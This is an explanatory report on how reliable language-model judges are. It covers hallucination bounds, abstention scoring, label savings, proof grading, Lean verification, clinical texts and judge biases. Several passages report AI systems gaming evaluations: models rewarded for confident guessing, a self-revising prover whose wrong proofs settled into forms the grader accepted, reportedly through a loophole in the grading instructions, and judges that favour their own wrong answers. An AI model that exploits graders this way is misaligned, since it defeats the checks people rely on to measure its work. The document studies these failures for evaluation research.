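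Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example in which written steps helped. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times for only the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word one letter at a time and correctly answered 1. However, a fixed-depth circuit can count letters, so the theorem doesn't explain V3's failure. A more likely cause is that it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens.

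People have a similar limit. Hardly anyone could give the final order of the cups after hearing two hundred swaps without keeping track along the way, but most people could do it with pencil and paper. The theorem is a reason not to ask a judge model for an immediate verdict on a long calculation, computer program or proof. It does not apply to a judge that can reason in writing for as long as the task requires.

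### Why predicting text leads to false statements

The diagonal argument doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a minimum rate for one kind of error. They assume ideal conditions: the training text contains no falsehoods, and each document states at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule would let a learner work out one from the others.

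They also assume that the model is calibrated, in the sense that the pieces of information it generates with a given probability make up about the same share of real text. This concerns how often the model produces statements rather than the confidence it expresses in them. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards this kind of calibration.

The proof relies on an estimate developed by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a large sample of text appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in fresh text will be ones that the sample did not contain. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen facts about 20% of its probability. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber them. Each person has one birthday and 364 dates that are wrong. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods, which gives

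rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as the ratio of false alternatives to true ones rises. Kalai and Vempala find no such minimum for facts that appear repeatedly, or for systematic facts such as sums. Articles and books are usually mentioned in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references.

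The theorem also defines truth narrowly. According to a paper that extends this framework (*Innovation*, 2026), a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the distribution that the documents come from. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one.

Kalai and colleagues later generalised the result by turning the language model into a judge. Half of the statements it judges are valid, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in text, and the other half are errors picked at random. If there are E possible errors, the judge accepts any statement to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E.

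This judge can make two kinds of mistake. When it accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes generate it. When it rejects valid statements that make up, say, 10% of real text, calibration requires the model to give about 10% of its own probability to rejected statements. The valid ones among them can account for only a little of this, because they are few and each gets at most 1/E. Errors must account for the rest. Adding the two cases together gives

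rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The inequality also limits how often the judge is wrong. If a well-calibrated model generates false statements 10% of the time, and errors greatly outnumber valid statements, it misjudges at most about 5% of the items on this test. Models may not do as well when judging other language models' output, because the test uses random errors, which are easier to spot than the plausible ones that language models produce.

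According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, because its output would look nothing like ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

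People can't guess a stranger's birthday either, but they don't have to make claims about birthdays as often as such claims appear in print. The limit comes from rewarding models for matching text, and a different reward can remove it. Even then, if a fact is too obscure for a judge to remember, the judge has to look it up or withhold its verdict.

### Making it pay to abstain

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Some also use judge models, which may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

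The remedy is an old one, which some national exams for students also use. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only above that level of confidence. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9.

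The rule can reverse a ranking. The judge in the earlier example gave 60 answers with 90% confidence, 54 of them right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, only 11 of them right. Under ordinary marking, it scores 65 points if it gives all 100 answers and 54 if it withholds the 40 doubtful ones. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it scores 65 − 105 = −40 if it gives all 100 and 54 − 18 = 36 if it withholds the doubtful ones.

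With a penalty of 1, this judge would give all 100 answers, because its stated confidence is always above 50%. It would score 30 when it could have scored 48. The rule rewards honest abstention, but it doesn't help an overconfident judge identify which answers to withhold.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea with 4,326 factual questions on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to climb a leaderboard would not adopt it. When the researchers put the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at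 every penalty. For the runs without a penalty, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers.

The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. These results are about a year old, and the experiment measured how models answer questions, not how they grade. But a judge that must choose between pass and fail and is scored only on how often it agrees with the labels is also rewarded for guessing. Adding a "cannot tell" option would not change that unless the scoring changed too.

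### How many reference labels a judge can save

Even an imperfect judge model might make evaluation cheaper if researchers could measure its errors and correct for them. Suppose a judge passes 82% of a new model's answers. Experts grade a sample of 500 of those answers and pass 77%, while the judge passes 83% of the same sample. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 76%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average bias, but the correction has sampling error because it comes from only 500 labels.

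In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved how much such methods can save. They assume pass-or-fail scores, a random sample, correct expert labels, and a judge whose verdicts cost almost nothing. They show that an optimally weighted version of this correction is the best unbiased method, unless researchers also model how the judge's errors depend on the individual question. Their main argument, in shortened form, is as follows.

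Let b be the share of the new model's answers that are correct, and a the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. Without a judge, the variance of a single expert label is b(1 − b). After the judge has given its verdict, the remaining variance is r(1 − r), where r is the probability that an answer is correct given that verdict. With unlimited verdicts, the share of expert labels still needed for the same precision is

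k = average of r(1 − r) / [b(1 − b)].

A perfect judge makes r either 0 or 1, so k is 0. A judge whose verdicts carry no information leaves r equal to b, so k is 1.

The larger of r and 1 − r is at least one half, so r(1 − r) is at least half of the smaller one. The average of the smaller one is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve by guessing from the judge's verdict whether an answer is correct. Trusting the verdict gives an error rate of 1 − a, and ignoring it and always guessing "correct" gives 1 − b. If a and b are both at least one half, reversing the verdict or always guessing "incorrect" is no better. So if the judge is no more accurate than the model, the lowest possible error rate is at least 1 − b. Therefore

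k ≥ ½(1 − b) / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b) ≥ ½.

The judge can save at most half of the labels. For a model that is right 80% of the time, an evaluation that needed 1,000 expert labels would still need at least 625.

A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more labels. If its error rate is ε times the model's, where ε is less than 1, the same argument gives k ≥ ε/2. A judge that makes a fifth as many errors as the model could therefore reduce the labels needed to as little as a tenth. A judge can be this much more accurate when it is a top model grading a much weaker one, or when grading is much easier than the task itself.

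In experiments with two well-known benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that judges could save more than half of the labels only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The savings were often well below half. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two families of correction methods and finds that the best estimator depends on the same quantity, the expected true label given the judge's verdict.

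Without correction, a fairly accurate judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, so it penalises a model for being right where the judge is wrong. Model A gets 95 points and model B gets 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. By contrast, Dorner and colleagues found that a simulated judge with only 60% accuracy kept the order of real models almost intact, because its errors were random.

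*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that what researchers can learn without reference labels depends on the grading scale. On a pass-or-fail scale, suppose the judge passes a share p of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with a true score of b then gets a pass rate of f + b(p − f). As long as p is greater than f, a higher pass rate means a better model, even if nobody knows p or f. The example of models A and B breaks the assumption that p is the same for every model.

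When a judge can give three or more grades, even unlimited data from it may not show which of two models is better. Suppose a judge gives all of model B's answers a 2, and gives model A a 1 on 40% of its answers and a 3 on the other 60%. If the judge is always right, model A is better, with an average of 2.2. But the judge might give a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 1. Then 80% of model A's answers deserve a 1 and 20% deserve a 3, so its true average is 1.4 and model B is better. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so researchers can tell the cases apart only with some labels or prior knowledge of how the judge goes wrong.

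None of these results is specific to language models. Dorner and colleagues say theirs also covers crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade, and Vossler and colleagues build on methods for assessing medical tests when no perfect test exists. The results limit what researchers can find out with few expert labels, but they don't limit how accurate a judge can become. They matter most for a new model that is better than every available judge, because its developers will still need many expert labels to evaluate it.

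### Do errors accumulate with length?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a simpler argument against models that write one token after another, and uses it to support a different architecture. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 tokens are all correct is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With a 0.1% chance of error per token, it is still only 37%. On this reasoning, almost every long answer goes wrong, and improving the model only makes the error come later.

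The arithmetic is right, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every token is equally risky, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. The result is very different if recovery is possible. Suppose a line of reasoning goes off track with probability 1% at each token and, once off track, returns with probability 10% at each token. As the text gets longer, the probability of being on track levels off at 10/(1 + 10), or about 91%, rather than falling toward zero. With a recovery rate of 1%, it levels off at 50%.

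*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption of equal risk, arguing that errors cluster at a few key tokens, such as the choice of a method, while most of the others follow easily from the context. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tokens have an error rate of 1% and the other 990 have one of 0.001%. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is then about 90%. The paper also notes that models routinely correct themselves mid-text.

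*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates a milder version of LeCun's worry, that an early error may spread because the model can't delete a token it has written. But the model can still write "that was wrong" and start again.

If errors are not independent, the predicted failure rate can also be worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which each earlier error raises the risk of later ones. The chance of failure at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the risk at the first step and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the risk at step 50 is about 11%. The paper presents this model as qualitative and does not estimate c from data. GPT-4's mistake over the price of Benjamin's books is consistent with it.

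How far an error spreads probably depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a bound in which damage depends on how strongly later positions rely on earlier ones. It treats code as a case where this dependence is mostly local, and poetry as one where an early mistake can spoil the whole text. A judge's reasoning could be of either type. One bad comment in a list of separate comments on an essay need not affect the others, but if the judge misreads the question at the start, everything that follows may be wrong.

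Writing one token at a time does not itself cause errors. As Kalai and Vempala note, the probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A model with exactly the right probability at every step would therefore produce each document exactly as often as it occurs. People also write one word after another, and a person who got every hundredth word wrong and never revised would do as badly as LeCun's calculation predicts.

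LeCun's argument therefore identifies a risk of long reasoning rather than a fundamental limit on judge models. A judge that returns only a letter has almost no text in which errors could accumulate, but it has to reach its verdict in one pass. Writing out its reasoning lets a judge solve harder problems, but it may build on an early mistake. Whether the extra steps make its verdicts more accurate depends on how often it corrects such mistakes, which researchers have to measure.

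## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A judge also catches more mistakes when the answer is easier to check. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one by looking for the digits 1 to 9 in every row, column and box and comparing the grid with the original clues. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. If all judging were like this, a model could reliably judge answers that it couldn't have produced.

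### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system checks answers and how well it produces them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it as verification accuracy minus generation accuracy. Generation accuracy is the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt. Verification accuracy is the share it gets right when it attempts each problem several times and a selection rule picks one of the answers. A model that solves 40% of problems in a single attempt, and whose picked answers are right 55% of the time, has a gap of 15 percentage points.

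The selection rule can be a judge's verdict or a majority vote. Majority voting produced positive gaps on three of the paper's test sets. It works when the right attempts agree and the wrong ones differ from one another, and it doesn't assess any of the answers. A positive gap from voting therefore doesn't prove that a model can recognise a mistake.

A long proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is much harder to check than a sudoku. Each step relies on earlier ones, so one hidden error can invalidate the whole proof. A judge that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will find fault with about 45% of correct 60-step proofs (1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45). If the judge is made more lenient to avoid this, it becomes more likely to miss a real error.

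A judge can read a short story or a hospital discharge letter in seconds, but no calculation or set of rules can settle whether its verdict is right, so the reference labels have to come from people.

Checking can also be as hard as answering when the question is about a single fact. A judge whose training data didn't include someone's birthplace can't confirm the answer "Portland" from the answer alone. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap between checking and answering on one set of factual questions. The paper's own experiments with invented facts found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

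*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions to hard problems step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. Beating that share is a low standard, though, because a judge that accepted every step would agree with the human graders on exactly that share of steps.

### How a plausible wrong answer gets past a judge

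Without a reference solution, a judge has to work out the right answer itself, often by solving the problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge each other's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) told judges to use their own answers as the reference, and their verdicts got worse on the questions they had answered wrongly.

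Whether a judge caught a wrong solution depended more on which model had written it than on the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large model, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one error, so easier problems don't explain the difference. The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while the stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

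In such a case, a judge that can't solve the problem has little to go on except how well the solution reads. Ben was in the same position when he judged references by their appearance, which worked well until students began inventing good-looking ones. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern also held for the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how judges come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed step and agrees with it. In other cases it supplies a missing argument itself and then gives the proof credit for it, which a grader should not do. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, and to fail it if the repair is more than trivial.

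The open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs when given twelve prompts that targeted different weaknesses. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. The model therefore had enough mathematical ability to find most of the errors, but needed directions on where to look. But a judge that failed a proof whenever the model objected under any of the prompts would not have been a good one, because under some prompts the model rejected more than a third of correct proofs.

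Judges are worst at catching their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 37% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 68% at the highest. This makes sense if a judge solves the problem again and repeats its original mistake.

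### What a reference changes

A judge with a reference solution doesn't have to solve the problem itself. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given the correct answer could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

If the answer is short, the judge then only needs to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built such a grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers. Simple matching programs are less reliable, and one that expects "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" may reject "all real numbers except −4". According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science.

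Proofs are harder to grade, because a correct proof may look nothing like the reference. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different kinds of help improved the grading. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, and six models then scored them under four conditions. The table shows how many points above the experts each judge scored on average. Negative numbers mean the judge scored below them.

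| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Every judge was too generous when it had only the problem and the proof. A reference solution helped somewhat, but a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them, helped far more. Five of the six judges had their smallest average error with the marking scheme alone. The sixth, o3, did best with both the marking scheme and the reference solution, and its average error fell from 1.68 points to 0.96. The marking schemes were based on the reference solutions, so the judges seem to have benefited from having someone else work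 out which parts of the solution mattered.

### Proof graders compared with people

The best-known grader of this kind is Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues also built from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They tested it on 840 solutions from 14 public models to 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The correlation between its scores and those of human experts was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems that Google had tried on the advanced problems, the correlation was 0.87.

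These correlations compare each model's average score over 30 problems. If a grader's score for a single proof is typically off by 2 points, and the errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is off by only about 0.4 (2 divided by the square root of 30). A grader that overscored every model by the same amount would also have a perfect correlation. ProofAutoGrader can therefore rank models well and still misgrade many individual proofs.

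Luong and colleagues found that the automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. They recommend using it alongside human checking when individual grades matter, and they relied on human experts for their main results on proofs.

In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2026) cited the correlation of 0.93 but warned that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. AI authorship can't fully explain the lower accuracy, since AI models had also written the 840 solutions behind the correlation. The difference between average scores and single proofs matters more. ProofAutoGrader chose the correct grade band out of four for 59.4% of 1,000 AI-written proofs that people had graded. Without a reference, the same model was correct for only 44.3%. Even with the reference, it gave a passing score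 of 6 or 7 to 31.7% of the proofs that people had failed.

In August, Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used the same collection to test five newer judges, each given a reference solution. The judges agreed with people on 79.5 to 87.5% of the 200 proofs in the main sample. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, because people had failed 143 of them.

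Grayzel then had three of the models grade all 1,000 proofs and passed a proof only if all three did. This rule passed 310 proofs, of which people had failed 45, or about one in seven. People had given 32 of the 45 a borderline score of 4 or 5, and the judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7. Compared with ProofAutoGrader, the rule passed far fewer of the proofs that people had failed (about 7%) but rejected more of the proofs that people had passed (22%, compared with 6%).

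The best cheap models in Grayzel's study were no worse than the expensive ones at pass-or-fail decisions. Naik and colleagues, who gave their judges no reference, had found that smaller models trailed larger ones by up to about 10 percentage points. Grayzel suggests that having a reference spares the judge work it would otherwise have to do. This fits the idea that judges without a reference fail largely because they can't solve the problem themselves.

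*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) had less favourable results. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.76 (a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily). None of the 14 models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material, because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

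The planted errors sit inside otherwise excellent proofs, so a judge can't rely on a general impression of quality. This probably partly explains the poor results, but the test also asked for exact partial credit, which is harder than deciding between pass and fail. It covered only six problems. Ospanov and colleagues improved grading by having a model argue for every possible score and then rate the arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, still below the experts' 0.76.

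### Selecting answers to please a judge

In all of these tests, the judge grades a fixed set of answers. But developers often generate many answers and keep the one the judge rates highest. A wrong answer that the judge overrates is then likely to be chosen.

A judge is much less useful on problems that a model rarely solves, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a test where half of the answers are right, 90% of those it accepts are right. Now suppose the model solves a hard problem in only 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are right and the judge accepts 9 of them, but it also accepts 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Only about 8% of the accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that share.

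*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) examines the same effect for scores. Assume that the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers both follow a normal distribution, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of N answers, then, measured in standard deviations above the average,

expected true quality = ρ × expected highest score among N answers.

With ρ = 0.5 and 16 answers, the winner's score is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only about 0.9 above. With 4,096 answers, the figures are about 3.6 and 1.8. As the number of answers grows, the chosen answer gets better, but the judge overestimates its quality by more.

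Even that improvement depends on the correlation holding for the most extreme answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which it failed to hold. As they optimised answers against a fixed reward model, its scores kept rising, but the answers' true quality rose and then fell.

Selecting from a small number of proofs can still work well. Ma and colleagues let different graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The experts' picks averaged 4.62 out of 7, and those of a simple pass-or-fail judge averaged 2.48. The researchers' best grader, which combined several runs and had a reference solution and a marking scheme, picked proofs that averaged 4.14.

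A judge is under more pressure when a model sees its objections and revises the proof to meet them. Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for a wrong proof that has settled into a form the judge accepts. One of their examples comes from Luong and colleagues' tests of a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, criticised and revised its own proofs. For 28 of the 30 advanced problems, the system produced a solution that got a perfect score in five separate checks, and most of these solutions were completely wrong. When Dang and colleagues ran the system once, they found only one such case, so the failure rate is uncertain. In that case the model had stated that its solution was incomplete, and they attribute the solution's acceptance to a loophole in the grading instructions.

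To counter this, Dang and colleagues take a doubtful step out of the proof and have fresh copies of the model try to prove both the step and its negation. Without the surrounding argument, the model has less reason to accept the step. Their system scored 55% on the advanced problems with this method and 34.3% without it, on the same computation budget. But ProofAutoGrader assigned these scores, so its weaknesses affect them.

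### What a formal checker adds

A formal proof checker removes this problem for the proofs it can read. In Lean, the most widely used formal proof language in recent AI work, the author writes the theorem, the definitions and every step of the proof as code. A small program then checks that each step follows from fixed rules. Confident phrasing and a familiar style don't affect the result, and a wrong proof is no more likely to pass after a model has made a million attempts.

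In November 2026 this made it possible to check a proof that nobody could have refereed by hand so quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

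By contrast, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, and everything after it can still look reasonable. Lean would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign. We can't tell from the three withdrawals how many other errors the manuscripts contained, whereas a proof that passes Lean has no invalid steps.

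Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose someone writes instead that for every N there is a prime p such that, if p is greater than N, then p + 2 is also prime. This is trivially true because p = 3 works for every N, as 5 is prime. Lean would accept a short, correct proof of this statement, but it wouldn't be a proof of the conjecture.

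People therefore still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, this is far less work than reading 17 million lines. They also have to decide whether a theorem matters, since Lean accepts pointless theorems as well as important ones.

### Clinical texts

Nobody can state in Lean that a discharge summary is useful to the next doctor. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six open models with clinical experts at judging such material, using German texts from one university hospital. The models scored summaries of medical reports and nursing records, chose between pairs of discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to patients.

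The researchers then asked what would have changed if a judge had replaced the experts. For each format, they used one of the judges that matched the experts best. The judge put 57.2% of the scores in a different category and picked a different winner in 41.7% of the comparisons. It missed a fairly low 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical, but it raised many false alarms.

Replacing the panel with a single expert would have changed some of these results too. On the nursing summaries, most judges were about as close to the panel's scores as the human benchmark was, though on the report summaries all of them were further away. But much of the judge's error was systematic, so running it again and averaging the scores would not correct it. On the report summaries, it scored conciseness about 1.3 points too high and accuracy about 0.7 points too high on a five-point scale,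 and it scored thoroughness too low.

The judge also favoured machine-written text more than the experts did. The experts chose the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge chose it in 66.3%. Other judges favoured the machine-written summaries more strongly than the model that wrote them did, so self-preference is not the main explanation.

On the scored texts, the judges' errors were slightly smaller on average where the experts all agreed, which should be the clearest cases. Pakull and colleagues stress that the judges' ratings diverged most from the experts' on these same texts, but their measure compares the whole spread of ratings and is stricter when every expert gives the same score.

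Adding detailed rules for each criterion made all six models' scores less accurate, whereas marking schemes had made the grading of proofs more accurate. A marking scheme names steps that a judge can look for in a proof, but a judge applying a rule about conciseness must still decide which details a doctor doesn't need. Worked examples helped more than rules for scoring, but no type of prompt improved any model in all three formats. Privacy rules on patient data limited the study to models that a hospital can run itself, so the leading commercial models might do better. Pakull and colleagues support using current judges to flag texts for clinicians to review, but not to replace the clinicians.

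## What larger models and longer reasoning have changed

Developers can build a stronger judge than the ones in the hospital study by scaling a model, which means using more parameters, data or training computation without changing the basic design. They can also release a new generation, which usually changes the training as well as the size. Users can give a judge more test-time compute for each verdict by letting it reason for longer or asking it repeatedly. These changes have greatly reduced some judging errors and barely affected others.

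### Correctness and preference

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judge models. The models differed most on *JudgeBench*, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct and guessing would give 50% agreement. The agreement figures in the table exclude ties.

| Judge model (release) | Agreement on *JudgeBench* | Kappa on *JudgeBench* | Kappa on MT-Bench |
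|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.1% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o was wrong on a third of the pairs in *JudgeBench*, and Claude Opus 4.6 on fewer than one in twenty. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on some of its questions, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

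On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. The highest agreement rate was 85.1%, about the same as GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher agreement rate on *JudgeBench* than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa. If the labels are evenly split between A and B, that can't happen when both statistics are calculated from the same verdicts. It can happen if the agreement rate leaves out ties and kappa counts them as disagreements, as in the study's MT-Bench figures. On that assumption, Gemini declared a tie on about 5% of the pairs and Claude on about 2%.

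Disagreement among the human raters explains part of the plateau on MT-Bench. Leaving ties aside, a judge that always gave the majority's preference would match a single rater about 89% of the time, as calculated earlier. A judge that predicts the majority's preference with probability a would match a rater with probability

0.89a + 0.11(1 − a).

The judges' agreement rates ran from 78.8% to 85.1%, which corresponds to values of a from about 87% to 95%. The labels limit how high the scores can go and shrink the differences between judges by about a fifth. Without that effect, the judges would still be only 8 points apart, compared with 32 points on *JudgeBench*. The scores plateau mostly because the weaker judges already predict preferences well, though they are much worse at working out which answer is right.

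Other preference tests leave more room for improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with human raters on PandaLM, a set of broad pairwise comparisons. The best judge had a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for the human raters.

Judges fall short on preferences partly because their priorities differ from the raters'. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The study then weighted the attributes to match the reference labels, which were mostly preferences. Applying these weights to the judges' existing comparisons raised agreement with the labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing the models. A judge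 can evidently score lower because it values detail more than the raters do, and a larger model won't necessarily share the raters' taste. Different priorities don't explain all of the disagreement, however, because judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

### Order and length

Norman and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B changed its preference on 7.7% of pairs in MT-Bench and 25.3% in *JudgeBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs on just under 4% of pairs in MT-Bench and about 2% in *JudgeBench*. A judge may rely on the order when it can't work out which answer is correct, so position bias should shrink as ability grows.

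Position bias doesn't shrink with every release, however. On average across MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 favoured answers in one position more strongly than GPT-4o did, with position biases of 0.083 and 0.094 against 0.045.

The evidence on length is less clear. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict for every judge, and they conclude that verbosity bias has become small. This is hard to reconcile with *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which found that people had chosen the longer answer in about 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons. A judge that agrees with people on 80% of those comparisons must choose the longer answer at least half of the time. If its errors are unrelated to length, it will do so about 62% of the time, which should produce a clearly positive correlation. The near-zero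 result may come from the way Norman and colleagues combined the verdicts from the two orders in which the answers were shown.

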